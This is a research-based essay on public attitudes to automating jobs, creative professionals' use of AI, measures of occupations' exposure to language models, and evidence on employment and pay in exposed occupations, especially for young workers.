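People may want to keep AI out of a job because they think it would do the job badly, or because they think it is wrong for a machine to do it at all. Only the first objection should fade as AI improves. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School designed their 2025 paper "Performance or Principle" to distinguish the two. They asked 2,357 US adults to rate jobs from a list of 940 occupations twice, first with AI as it was and then imagining an AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people. Support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58%, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*.

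Friis and Riley also measured how far people found the use of AI in a job wrong whatever its benefits. Clergy, childcare workers and therapists remained off limits even when the imagined AI was better and cheaper. Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?* puts the share of such occupations at 12% and includes artists, athletes and funeral directors among them. Artists are not typical of the group, however. The Harvard institute says the protected jobs share caregiving, emotional labour, public speaking and spiritual leadership, and painting a picture does not obviously involve any of these.

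Most opposition to AI in particular jobs seems to depend on what AI can do. But even with the better and cheaper AI, 42% of occupations lacked support for automation. If that group includes all the morally protected jobs, people don't support automating another 30% of occupations even though they don't consider it morally wrong. A likely reason is worry about jobs. Someone may oppose automating a warehouse because its workers need their wages, without doubting that the machine works or objecting to it on moral principle. Telling this person that the machine is better and cheaper only makes the threat to wages more credible. Dividing objections into doubts about performance and moral principles therefore leaves out one of the most common reasons for objecting.

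The question about an imagined AI is also hard to apply to art. A respondent can easily picture a program that enters data faster and with fewer errors. But someone who values a portrait because another person looked closely at the sitter may reject the premise that a program could do the job "better". Experiments can test whether audiences value a picture less when they know that AI made it.

People object far less to AI that helps workers than to AI that replaces them. According to the Poznań page, 94–96% of Friis and Riley's respondents accepted AI as a tool that supports human work. Hardly anyone would therefore object to an illustrator using AI to prepare files for the printer, even among people who want illustration to remain a human job.

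In its Public Record survey, Anthropic asked respondents how well AI could do each of 14 workplace tasks today, and how much AI they wanted in each task in their own jobs. About 75% thought AI was at least as good as people at research, compared with only 44% for service and support. Respondents were more willing to have AI involved in a task the better they thought it could do it, which is consistent with many objections being about performance.

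Yet on most of the tasks, a majority wanted no AI involvement, and nearly half wanted none even in research and data analysis, where they rated AI most able. No more than a quarter doubted its ability at research, so roughly a fifth of all respondents must have thought it as good as a person and still not wanted it. Some of them may have objected on principle or feared for their jobs. Others may have chosen "no involvement" because they do no research at work. Anthropic names only research, data analysis, and service and support among the 14 tasks, so the published results do not show where creative work would rank.

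Some people object to AI art on moral grounds. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports two studies of attitudes to four uses of AI, including art, companionship and legal work. Most participants did not oppose AI. But most opponents of each of those three uses disregarded its possible risks and benefits, and most opponents overall said their view would stay the same even if AI proved beneficial. They may be overconfident, since it is easy to say that one's mind is made up. The researchers also found that a single underlying attitude best explained people's views of all four uses. People who object to AI art on principle therefore probably object to other uses of AI too, so their objection may not be much evidence of what is special about art.

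### How creative professionals draw the line

Creative professionals' views on which parts of their work to hand over to AI are more mixed than the survey averages. Anthropic (2025) used Claude to interview 125 of them for 10 to 15 minutes each. Nearly half were writers and about a fifth were visual artists. In the accompanying survey, 97% said AI saved them time and 68% said it improved the quality of their work.

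Many used AI for the tasks around their main creative work. A novelist wrote faster because research had become less daunting. A photographer had AI do the routine editing, which cut the time to deliver pictures from 12 weeks to about three. A social media manager, by contrast, was glad that AI left more time for filming and editing, the favourite parts of the job. The photographer found editing a chore while the social media manager enjoyed it, so a single list of tasks to reserve for people would not suit them both. Such differences may help to explain why the workers in Shao and colleagues' study disagreed so much about the same task.

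All 125 creative workers wanted to stay in control of what they made, but many admitted that AI sometimes made the creative decisions. One artist estimated the split at 60% AI and 40% their own ideas, and a musician reluctantly admitted that a plugin did most of the work. Automation can apparently spread into work that people say they want to keep, without anyone deciding to give it up. Some of the reasons for using AI were economic. One artist expected to have to keep using it, and even to start selling generated work, to make a living.

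These professionals were probably more favourable to AI than most of their colleagues. Anthropic recruited them through crowdwork platforms, and almost all were already getting some use out of AI, so the sample must include few artists who refuse to use it. They also knew that an AI was interviewing them. In the same project, 65% of interviewees across all the groups said that AI mainly helped them, and 35% said that it mainly did tasks for them. In records of actual conversations with Claude, the split was 47% to 49%. The two samples were different, and users may rework what Claude gives them after a conversation ends, but creative professionals may also be handing more work to AI than they say.

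Social pressure probably affects what they admit. About 70% of the creative professionals mentioned trying to manage how their peers judged their AI use. An illustrator who has no objection to an image program may still avoid it because they want to be seen drawing their own pictures. In the general sample of 1,000 workers, 69% mentioned a similar concern about stigma at work.

### Losing a job to a machine or to a person

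Surveys of which tasks people want to keep cannot easily separate the threat to income from the threat to self-respect. Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019) separated the two in *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*. Participants read about a firm that needed to cut costs and could replace its employees with either new staff or robots. Some imagined this happening to others, and some imagined losing their own jobs. Reynolds (2019), in *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers*, reports that 67% of the first group preferred that people take over the work, compared with only 40% of the second.

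The explanation is that people compare themselves less with machines than with other people, so losing a job to a robot hurts their self-worth less. The same participants thought a robot was the greater threat to their economic future. Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers, explains in Erasmus University's *Most workers would prefer to be replaced by a robot* (2019) that people see a robot's advantage as permanent, so their skills may be obsolete for good. Someone who loses a job to a better human worker has lost to only one competitor and may still have skills that other employers want.

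Boston University's *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* (2019) reports that when people imagined losing their own jobs, the threat to self-worth outweighed the threat to future income. Most were willing to accept being replaced by a robot, even though it looked worse for their finances, because being replaced by another person hurt their pride more. This is good evidence that work matters to people for more than money, but it gives less support to the idea that AI is an especially grave threat to self-worth.

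Most participants were only imagining a job loss, but the researchers found the same effects among people who had recently become unemployed. A greater limitation is that a 2019 study of robots may not apply to creative work in 2026. Few people would compare themselves with a robot that packs boxes, but an illustrator can hardly avoid comparing a drawing with a program's version of the same scene, and may then lose the protection that comes from not comparing. The researchers also didn't study what happens when a machine makes a whole craft seem less remarkable.

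The Technical University of Munich's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019) also covers a mixed case that resembles much creative work today, in which the replacement is a person who relies on AI. This threatened self-worth less than an ordinary human replacement did. One creative director in Anthropic's interviews had stopped hiring a product photographer who cost $2,000 a day, and acknowledged that this gain was "another creative's loss". A photographer in that position may take the lost work less personally than if a better photographer had won it, but has more reason to fear not finding other clients.

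## Which occupations language models can affect

Editors and graphic designers were among the workers least willing to hand their tasks to AI, but their reluctance does not determine how much of the work AI could do. Writers and translators rank at or near the top in studies of what language models are capable of, but programmers, customer service staff and data entry clerks rank above them in studies of what people use AI for at work. Designers and other visual artists rank lower than writers on most measures.

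### How Eloundou and colleagues scored occupations

Economists had already scored occupations for their exposure to earlier kinds of AI, for example by matching the wording of patents with lists of job tasks. Most research on exposure to language models builds on *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which covered the whole US economy. The team, mostly from OpenAI, used 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks from the O\*NET database. O\*NET also links most tasks to more general activities found in many occupations, such as negotiating contracts.

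For each task or activity, the raters had to decide whether access to a language model would at least halve the time that a worker of average skill needs, with no loss of quality. They chose among three labels:

- **E1:** the model alone, through a chat window, would halve the time. Writing, editing, translating and summarising a text of moderate length all count.
- **E2:** the model alone would not halve the time, but software built on top of it could, for example by looking up recent facts, searching a company's files or making pictures.
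- **E0:** neither would halve the time. Tasks that need physical work or a lot of personal contact belong here.

The team counted quality as equal if whoever received the work would not notice or mind that a model had helped. This test is sensible for a payroll correction but harder to apply to art, because about half of Americans told Pew they would like a painting less if they learned that AI had made it. On a strict reading, a painting for those people would be E0 however good it was.

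To see how the labels turn into scores, take an imaginary staff writer at a magazine whose job has ten tasks. Four are E1: drafting articles from notes, rewriting them to length, proofreading and translating. Three are E2: checking recent facts, summarising long reports and making an illustration. The other three are E0: interviewing people in person, visiting places and speaking at events. Eloundou and colleagues calculated three scores, which for this writer come to:

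- E1 alone: 4 ÷ 10 = 0.40
- E1 + 0.5 × E2: (4 + 1.5) ÷ 10 = 0.55
- E1 + E2: (4 + 3) ÷ 10 = 0.70

They treated E1 alone as a lower limit and E1 + E2 as an upper limit. The middle score gives E2 tasks half credit because somebody still has to build and pay for the extra software they depend on. In parts of their analysis, they gave the tasks that O\*NET calls "core" twice the weight of the others. If the writer's four E1 tasks were not core and the other six were, the E1 score would fall from 0.40 to 0.25.

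The totals depend heavily on which score is used. Based on the human ratings, 3% of US workers had more than half of their tasks exposed when only E1 counted, and 49% did when E2 counted in full. The widely repeated figure of 19% comes from the middle score.

The authors and a group of people who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models labeled every activity and some of the tasks, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, labeled every task. The people and GPT-4 agreed 81% of the time on whether something was E1. Chance alone would produce about 75% agreement, because both gave that label to only about 15% of tasks. The correlation between their E1 ratings was 0.22, but it rose to 0.65 for E1 and E2 together, so they agreed much better on which tasks AI might one day speed up than on which it could already speed up by itself.

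### Where writers, designers, clerks and manual workers ranked

On the human raters' E1 score, interpreters and translators ranked highest, with 76.5% of their tasks exposed, followed by survey researchers (75.0%) and poets, lyricists and creative writers (68.8%). On the middle score, survey researchers (84.4%) ranked just above writers and authors (82.5%) and interpreters and translators (82.4%). When E2 counted in full, 15 occupations reached 100%, including writers and authors, web and digital interface designers, mathematicians and tax preparers.

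Designers rank near the top only on that last score because Eloundou and colleagues labeled making pictures E2. A designer's central task therefore added nothing to the E1 score and received half credit in the middle one. Graphic designers were also among the five occupations whose scores varied most.

Human raters placed writers among the most exposed occupations, while GPT-4 ranked clerical and technical work highest. On the E1 score, GPT-4 put mathematicians first (100%), followed by correspondence clerks (95.2%), blockchain engineers (94.1%), court reporters (92.9%) and proofreaders (90.9%). With E2 counted in full, it rated 86 occupations as completely exposed, including accountants, journalists and legal secretaries.

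Some results were odd. Animal scientists tied for fourth place on the human raters' E1 score. Barbers had fairly high exposure, which the paper attributes to not weighting tasks by their importance to the job.

Neither the human raters nor GPT-4 found any exposed tasks in 34 occupations. Except for athletes, these are all manual workers, including dishwashers, stonemasons, short-order cooks, motorcycle mechanics and slaughterhouse workers. On the middle score, exposure averaged 6% in occupations that need almost no preparation and 47% in those that usually need a bachelor's degree, such as graphic design.

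A later study, *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous? (2026)*, directly compares the working conditions of 754 occupations with their exposure to AI. The more exposed occupations tend to be less dull, less dirty and less dangerous. This holds for a measure of exposure to language models and for an older measure of exposure to AI in general. Part of the pattern comes from differences between broad families of jobs, such as office work and construction. Within families, the link is about half as strong for language models. These results support Maciejewska's complaint better than the study by Ranjit and colleagues, which looked mainly at computer work. But the newer study compares whole occupations, and a pleasant office job can still include dull paperwork that AI takes over first.

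### Records of what people use AI for

The 2023 scores are judgements about what AI could do. Chatbot companies also have records of what people ask their chatbots, and since 2025 their researchers have used these records to score occupations.

In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft analysed 200,000 conversations that Americans had with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot, between January and September 2024. Half were a random sample, and half were conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. A language model matched the user's goal and the chatbot's actions in each conversation separately to O\*NET's 332 mid-level work activities. If someone asks how to clear a jammed printer, the user's goal is to operate office equipment, and the chatbot is training someone to use it.

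Tomlinson and colleagues score an occupation by the activities that make it up, counting only those that account for at least 0.05% of what people used the chatbot for. For each activity, they multiply its importance to the occupation by how often the chatbot completed the user's task and how often it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. They add up the results, once for users' goals and once for the chatbot's actions, and average the two totals. For writers and authors, activities that meet the threshold make up 85% of the work, the chatbot completed 84% of the tasks, and it showed at least moderate ability 60% of the time. Multiplying these figures gives 0.43, close to the published score of 0.45, which the researchers calculated activity by activity.

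Interpreters and translators again came first, at 0.49, followed by historians (0.46) and writers and authors (0.45). Customer service representatives were seventh (0.41). Seven of the 40 highest-scoring occupations are in the official group for arts, design, entertainment, sports and media, but all seven work mainly with words: translators, writers, editors, reporters, technical writers, broadcast announcers and public relations specialists.

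The group as a whole came only fifth, at 0.24, behind computing, sales, office work and social services. Within it, media and communication workers scored 0.38, the highest of 94 narrower groups, while art and design workers scored 0.20, the same as waiters and bartenders. Copilot was particularly bad at making images, so few of a designer's central activities scored highly. Photographers were in the 95th percentile for users' goals, because people often asked the chatbot for help with the kind of things photographers do, but only in the 33rd for what the chatbot itself did. Image programs have improved a great deal since 2024, so the 0.20 for art and design workers is probably too low today.

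Anthropic's records show that Claude's use is spread less evenly across occupations. For its first Economic Index report, Anthropic (2025) sorted about a million conversations by the O\*NET task they resembled most. Computing accounted for 37.2% of them, though only 3.4% of US workers have computing jobs. Arts, design and media came second, with 10.3% of conversations and 1.4% of workers, while office and administrative work had 7.9% of conversations and 12.2% of workers. Creative and media work was therefore about seven times over-represented, and office work was under-represented. Most arts conversations were about writing and editing, because Claude could generate pictures only by writing code.

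These figures are shares of conversations, and Anthropic acknowledged that it could not tell whether someone asking for help with a chapter was a professional novelist or an accountant who writes as a hobby. In a June 2026 report in the same series, it classified conversations by what they produced and whether they were for work. More than 80% of those that produced creative writing were personal, largely fan fiction, invented worlds and poetry. Only 13% were for work, mostly scripts for short videos, screenplays and speeches. By contrast, 81% of conversations that produced blog posts and articles were for work, as were 80% of those that produced marketing copy, so the paid writing that people do with Claude is mainly commercial.

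How much people contribute when they write with Claude also depends on the product, even when their requests are similar. The typical chat that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, a version of Claude that works through a job on its own, the typical session that produces a blog post contains a single human instruction.

### Observed exposure

In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) of Anthropic combined the two approaches. Their observed exposure starts from records of Claude at work, both in chats and in the software of businesses that have built Claude into their own systems. A task scores zero unless it passes two tests. There must be at least 100 recorded work uses of it, and its middle score from Eloundou and colleagues must be at least 0.5, which means that the 2023 label was E1 or E2. A task that passes scores between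 0.5, if people use Claude only to help with it, and 1, if Claude always does it for them:

task score = 0.5 + 0.5 × automated share of uses

Suppose four of the staff writer's ten tasks have enough recorded uses to count. Half of the uses for drafting and rewriting are automated, so those two tasks score 0.75 each. Proofreading is fully automated and scores 1. Claude only assists with summarising long reports, so that task scores 0.5. The scores total 3, so if all ten tasks take equal time, observed exposure is 0.30, compared with the same writer's middle score of 0.55.

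Actual scores are mostly much lower than that. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, report scores from 0 to 0.73 across occupations, with an average of 0.08. Computer programmers, customer service representatives and data entry keyers have the highest scores.

Writers move down this ranking mostly because of how it counts use, rather than because of what Claude can write. Massenkoff and McCrory leave out personal use, which removes most of the fiction and poetry. They also give half credit to tasks that people do together with Claude, such as when a writer goes through 13 rounds on an article. Customer service moves up because companies can run whole enquiries through their own software.

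### Whether creative jobs lead

The table compares the top places on six measures. Percentages in the first three rows are shares of an occupation's tasks.

| Measure | What it rests on | Top places | Creative work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues, E1 | Human judgement | Translators and interpreters (76.5%), then survey researchers (75.0%), then poets and other creative writers (68.8%) | Creative writers third |
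| Eloundou and colleagues, E1 + 0.5 × E2 | Human judgement | Survey researchers (84.4%), writers and authors (82.5%), interpreters and translators (82.4%) | Writers second |
| Eloundou and colleagues, E1 | GPT-4's judgement | Mathematicians (100%), correspondence clerks (95.2%), blockchain engineers (94.1%) | None in the top five |
| Tomlinson and colleagues | Copilot conversations, 2024 | Interpreters and translators (0.49), historians (0.46), writers and authors (0.45) | Writers third, art and design workers far lower |
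| Anthropic's Economic Index | Share of Claude conversations | Computing (37.2%), arts and media (10.3%), education (9.3%) | Second, nearly all of it writing |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | Claude at work | Computer programmers, customer service representatives, data entry keyers | None in the top three |

Writers are among the occupations language models can affect most, along with translators, programmers and clerks. They rank at or near the top when a measure gives full weight to what a model can do with text, and lower when it counts only use at work and gives more weight to full automation. The fear that AI will replace creators is therefore well founded as far as AI's ability to write is concerned. These measures give weaker evidence for drawing and design, though largely because the studies used text models or early image tools. Rankings of occupations also don't account for how many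 people work in each. The US has 2.9 million customer service representatives, nearly 60 times the number of employed writers and authors, so even where the two occupations score alike, far more customer service representatives than writers face the change.

### Criticism of the scores

Researchers still use the 2023 labels in 2026, though several papers this year argue that they deserve less trust. Most of the criticism is about method, but some of it, if correct, would change which jobs rank highest.

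In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) objected that GPT-4's labels reflect only the model's prior assumptions about AI and jobs. GPT-4 was given no evidence about either and produced no reasoning that others could check. They asked newer models for labels in the same way, without evidence or reasoning, and more than 20% of the labels changed when they varied only the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters a model's answers. That share fell below 1.6% when they gave the models relevant news reports, research abstracts and survey data on working conditions, and had them reason step by step.

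The evidence also lowered many scores, including those for computing, business and finance, and management, and brought them closer to recorded use of Claude. Where the two methods disagreed, human and AI judges preferred the label backed by evidence in more than 72% of cases. These are good reasons to prefer the newer labels, but they don't prove the labels right, because a model can be consistently wrong. Low use of Claude may also mean only that a profession has been slow to adopt it, and Massenkoff and McCrory's measure of use already excludes every task that the 2023 labels classed as E0.

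The complaint about models' opinions does not apply to the human ratings, which Eloundou and colleagues treated as their main results. They acknowledged a different weakness in those ratings. The raters knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations, and they mostly did not know which jobs an activity belonged to. For example, someone who had never sold a poem had to judge whether ChatGPT could halve the time it takes to write one of equal quality.

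The same MIT group later published a second paper, *Who Counts as Exposed?*, in which Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) changed their diagnosis. Evidence, they now found, mainly moved all the scores up or down and did little to improve the order. What mattered most was the credit given to E2. If δ stands for that credit, an occupation's score is

score = share of E1 tasks + δ × share of E2 tasks

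and Eloundou and colleagues had set δ at one half. No data can show that one half is right, because the question is how much an unbuilt tool should count today.

The choice of δ affects how creative occupations rank in exposure, and it may explain why a ranking puts illustrators below writers. Suppose five of a copywriter's ten tasks are E1 and one is E2, while two of an illustrator's ten tasks are E1 and seven are E2, since illustration needs image software. With δ at 0, the copywriter scores 0.50 and the illustrator 0.20. At one half, both score 0.55. At 1, the copywriter scores 0.60 and the illustrator 0.90.

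In their own index, which uses seven models, Mouchel and colleagues rated an up-to-date AI system that can browse the web and use office software. After they adjusted the index to fit recorded use of Claude, the number of exposed workers was lower than under the 2023 scores when δ was one half, and higher when δ was 0. This is probably because current systems can do some tasks unaided that needed extra software in 2023, so those tasks have moved from E2 to E1. The adjustment also shifted exposure towards legal, financial and analytical work and towards better-paid jobs. That shift partly reflects who uses Claude, and they also published a version without the adjustment.

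Steele and Cruz compared seven measures of exposure, including one they built from Claude and ChatGPT records, and found that they differed markedly. They averaged five of them to give students steadier advice, and found that health care best combines good pay with low exposure. Averaging cancels errors only if the measures have different ones, and several of these share data. Massenkoff and McCrory used the 2023 labels, and Steele and Cruz drew on Anthropic's records too.

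Counting the tasks a machine can do does not show whether pay will rise or fall. Research by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson suggests that this depends on which tasks the machine takes over. Pay falls when it takes over the expert tasks, because more people can then do the job, and rises when it takes over the simple ones, because fewer people can do the work that remains. An illustrator who loses the drawing can therefore expect lower fees, while one who loses the invoicing can expect higher fees, even if both have the same exposure.

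Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, criticised both kinds of measure. Labels that raters assign from a written rubric do not test how well a model performs the task. Measures of use depend on private company data and cannot compare one model with another. They instead had a language model play a worker who does each task with a chatbot's help. The model listed every step, how long it normally takes and how much time the chatbot saves, so anyone can inspect and dispute the estimate.

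Wan and colleagues concluded that current models could save substantial time on at least half of the tasks in 46.6% of occupations. In 2023, human raters judged that 2.3% of occupations reached the halfway mark if they counted only tasks a language model could speed up by itself (E1), and 47.3% if they also counted tasks that would need additional software (E2). The studies define a worthwhile saving differently, so the similar figures may be partly coincidence, but they suggest that current models can now help with much of the work that once depended on future software. Wan and colleagues found little recorded use of Claude for 79.4% of the tasks with large predicted savings. Apart from physical work, the main obstacles were privacy and companies' closed computer systems.

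That finding undermines any ranking based on use. Nurses cannot paste a patient's file into a chatbot the way novelists can paste a chapter, so records of use probably make creative work look more exposed, relative to confidential work, than it would if exposure were measured only by what models can do. The method also has a weakness, because a model generates the worker, the steps and the minutes. These are still a model's judgments, though they are easier to check than GPT-4's labels were.

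All these scores leave out liability and safety. In *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, Gao and Huang (2026) had four language models rate 2,087 work activities for how well AI could do them, from 0 to 3, and for how much harm a mistake could cause, from 1 to 5. However able the AI is, an activity scores at most 0.3 if a mistake could lead to serious litigation, and zero if a mistake could injure or kill somebody. Data scientists score near the top, at about 0.70, while skilled manual trades and high-stakes care are at the bottom. Accounting for risk lowers scores most for occupations such as medicine, where AI can do much of the paperwork and some of the thinking but a person must answer for the result. Mouchel and colleagues had singled out the 48% exposure that the 2023 scores give general pediatricians as an overstatement.

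Gao and Huang checked the ratings with 31 experts, who agreed closely with the models on what AI can do but less well on risk. On the activities where the models disagreed most, the experts from law, ethics and management saw more risk than the models did. Gao and Huang assumed the caps rather than deriving them from what companies allow AI to do.

Their adjustment should leave most creative work near where it was. A clumsy slogan or a badly drawn hand in a poster injures nobody, and Gao and Huang regard errors in generated text as acceptable where little is at stake. Writers and designers therefore rise relative to nurses, lawyers and electricians, who move down the list. Creative work may be open to AI partly because mistakes in it do little harm, as Jan Eggers's comparison with bookkeeping suggested.

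### Whether worry follows exposure

People in more exposed jobs worry more about losing them. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) compares the observed exposure of interviewees' occupations with what they told Claude in interviews in December 2025. For every 10 points more exposure, the share who said AI was already replacing their role, or soon would, rose by 1.3 points. The quarter of people in the most exposed jobs mentioned the threat three times as often as the quarter in the least exposed. Software engineers, for instance, worried more than elementary school teachers. Early-career workers also worried more than senior ones.

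The slope predicts that the share of people who feel threatened is about 9.5 points higher in the most exposed occupation, at 73 points, than in one with no observed exposure, a smaller difference than "three times as often" suggests. Other factors must account for most of what makes a person feel threatened. Anthropic also had Claude infer each person's occupation and how threatened they felt from remarks in an open conversation, and errors in either would obscure the relationship.

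Creative workers are a partial exception to this pattern. Anthropic also compared how threatened people felt with how much AI had changed their speed of work. Among most respondents, the more AI sped up their work, the more threatened they felt. But people AI had slowed down, including some fine artists and writers, also felt threatened. These artists and writers found AI too rigid to help with their own work, but feared that its spread into their fields would make jobs harder to find. An artist who never uses a chatbot can lose commissions because clients use one instead, so data on artists' own AI use won't capture this risk.

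Two findings seem to conflict with the link between exposure and worry. In Anthropic's survey of the US public, people who used AI daily at work were less worried about job loss than people who never used it there. In the survey of Claude users that Anthropic launched in April 2026, the people who delegated most to AI were the most hopeful. Its researchers linked the answers of about 9,700 users to a sample of their sessions and worked out how many were automated, meaning that the person handed over a task with little or no further input. The survey asked what effect people expected AI to have over the next year on six aspects of their work: pay, job security, the chance of finding another job, meaning, autonomy and contact with other people.

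People with a larger share of automated sessions were more likely to expect a good effect on each of the six outcomes, with the largest differences for pay and for finding another job. They were also more likely to believe that AI was making their skills more valuable, but no more likely to report learning from it.

These results can all be true because they compare different things. Across occupations, people worry more where AI does more of the work. Within an occupation, people who use AI may feel more likely than their colleagues to keep their jobs. Or people who were already optimistic may hand more work to AI. Anthropic found much the same pattern after accounting for how long people had used Claude, which is some evidence against the second explanation but does not rule it out.

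Of the 9,700 respondents, only 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year. Of those, 38%, or about 4% of the whole sample, blamed AI. Respondents were more worried for others, and over a third put the chance of a junior colleague losing their job at more than 60%.

The result on meaning is the most relevant to creative work, because it runs against the idea that handing over tasks makes a job less meaningful. But about 30% of the respondents had computing jobs and 23% were managers. They were also regular users of Claude, and people who did not enjoy delegating to it had good reason not to use it regularly. A programmer may care mostly about the finished program and be glad to skip the typing, while for a novelist, writing the sentences may be the point of the job. The respondents' hopes for the economy in ten years are compatible with both attitudes. Over half described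 working alongside AI on things that matter to them, and about as many wanted it to take the tedious parts.

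## Employment and pay in exposed occupations

Few of the Claude users in Anthropic's survey expected to lose their own job to AI within a year. For the American workforce as a whole, that confidence has been reasonable so far. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. But employers are hiring very little. Payrolls fell by 6,000 that month. Forecasters had expected them to grow by 90,000, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, and the government also cut its figures for September and October by a combined 78,000.

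National totals like these are poor evidence for or against an effect of AI, because interest rates, trade, immigration and many other factors also affect them. Economists therefore check whether highly exposed jobs have fared worse than others.

### Comparing exposed jobs with the rest

Researchers usually sort occupations by exposure, most often with the 2023 labels from Eloundou and colleagues, and compare how employment in the more and less exposed groups changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. This method is called difference-in-differences.

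Suppose that in the four years after ChatGPT's release, the number of bookkeepers falls by 5% and the number of electricians grows by 5%. If bookkeepers had already been falling behind electricians by two percentage points a year, eight points of that 10-point gap would have opened anyway, and only two could be due to AI. Researchers therefore check for a pre-trend, meaning that the groups were already diverging before the release. Even a gap that opens right at the release may have another cause, since anything else that hurt office jobs in the same months could also produce it. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and much of the dispute is about how to separate the effect of higher rates from that of AI.

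American data make this harder because the government's linked wage records, which follow workers from one employer to the next, give their industry but not their occupation, according to Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026). A researcher can see that someone works for a bank, but not whether that person is a teller or a programmer. Economists therefore rely instead on private payroll files, household surveys and unemployment claims, each of which leaves out some workers.

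### The workforce as a whole

The Budget Lab at Yale University regularly checks the whole US labour market for signs of AI's effects. Its first edition examined how the mix of occupations had changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* argues that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, fewer people would be working in the jobs most at risk, but it reports a broadly stable market. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had hardly moved, and unemployed people were not increasingly coming from exposed jobs, according to NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?*.

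The lab's edition of 14 October 2026 reached much the same conclusion a year later. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), it found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, and no clear sign that changes in the mix of occupations had followed AI's arrival.

Few economists in this debate dispute the result for total employment. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the best-known research that points to harm from AI, also finds no widespread job losses. In its payroll data, employment grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. It finds harm in one age group.

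### Young workers in payroll records

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University first published their findings in August 2025 and have updated them since. They use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Their sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three fifths. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers show no such gap, and employment of 35-to-49-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%.

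Press reports have quoted shortfalls of 13%, 16% and 19% from successive versions of the study, but the last figure isn't comparable with the first two. The 13% and 16% come from a regression that adjusts for events at each firm, while the 19% comes from the simpler calculation above. By that calculation, the shortfall has widened by four points in eleven months, from 15% in July 2025.

The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. The rate at which young people leave or lose these jobs has fallen by at least as much as in the least exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge learned on the job, and that new graduates mostly have textbook knowledge.

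The most specific evidence that AI is responsible comes from how people use it. Using Anthropic's data on Claude conversations, the Stanford researchers separated occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where it mostly helps them. Each standard deviation increase in automation was associated with about 10% less employment growth among 22-to-25-year-olds, and this link weakened with age. Greater use of AI as a helper had no such link for young workers and was associated with slightly higher employment for workers over 40. A general slump in office work would not obviously produce this pattern.

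It is uncertain how far these results apply outside ADP's clients, because the sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. When the researchers repeated the comparison for 2022 to 2024 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was only 2.2 points and could have been zero, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP sample over the same period.

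The two sources give very similar results for professional services, information and finance, where the gap exceeds 20 points in both. They differ mainly on education, health and public administration, where exposed young workers do much better than others in the government survey. The Census Bureau has since changed how it weights that survey, which may explain part of the difference. The 19% figure is therefore good evidence about young office workers at established firms, but much weaker evidence about all young Americans.

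### Did the decline start before ChatGPT?

The main challenge on timing is *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, January 2026, revised October). It estimates unemployment risk for each month from January 2015 to October 2025 by dividing the number of people claiming unemployment insurance in each occupation and state by the number of people in that occupation. People in exposed occupations usually face a lower risk of unemployment than people in jobs like construction. That advantage grew during the pandemic and began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. After the release, the risk in the most exposed jobs levelled off, although AI was spreading quickly.

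Frank and colleagues also tracked graduates using more than ten million LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2021 and 2022 entered the most exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and this too began before ChatGPT. They were also less likely to get well-paid jobs in general. When each class is given 12 months to find work, 2023 graduates who went into exposed jobs still found them faster than their peers found work, which is the usual pattern. The raw figures show the reverse for the classes of 2023 and 2024, but the data end in December 2024, so the latest classes had less time to find work.

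The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they partly measure different things. People who have never had a job generally can't claim unemployment insurance, so a firm that stops hiring graduates adds almost nothing to the claims data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that this kind of cut in hiring accounts for their gap. The LinkedIn profiles cover new graduates, but not those of 2025 and 2026.

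Frank and colleagues list several pressures on office work in early 2022. The steepest rise in interest rates in four decades made borrowing and expansion more expensive. Technology firms were cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. A change in US tax law required firms to spread the deduction of software development costs over five years, which made programmers more expensive. Remote work may also have changed which junior staff were worth employing.

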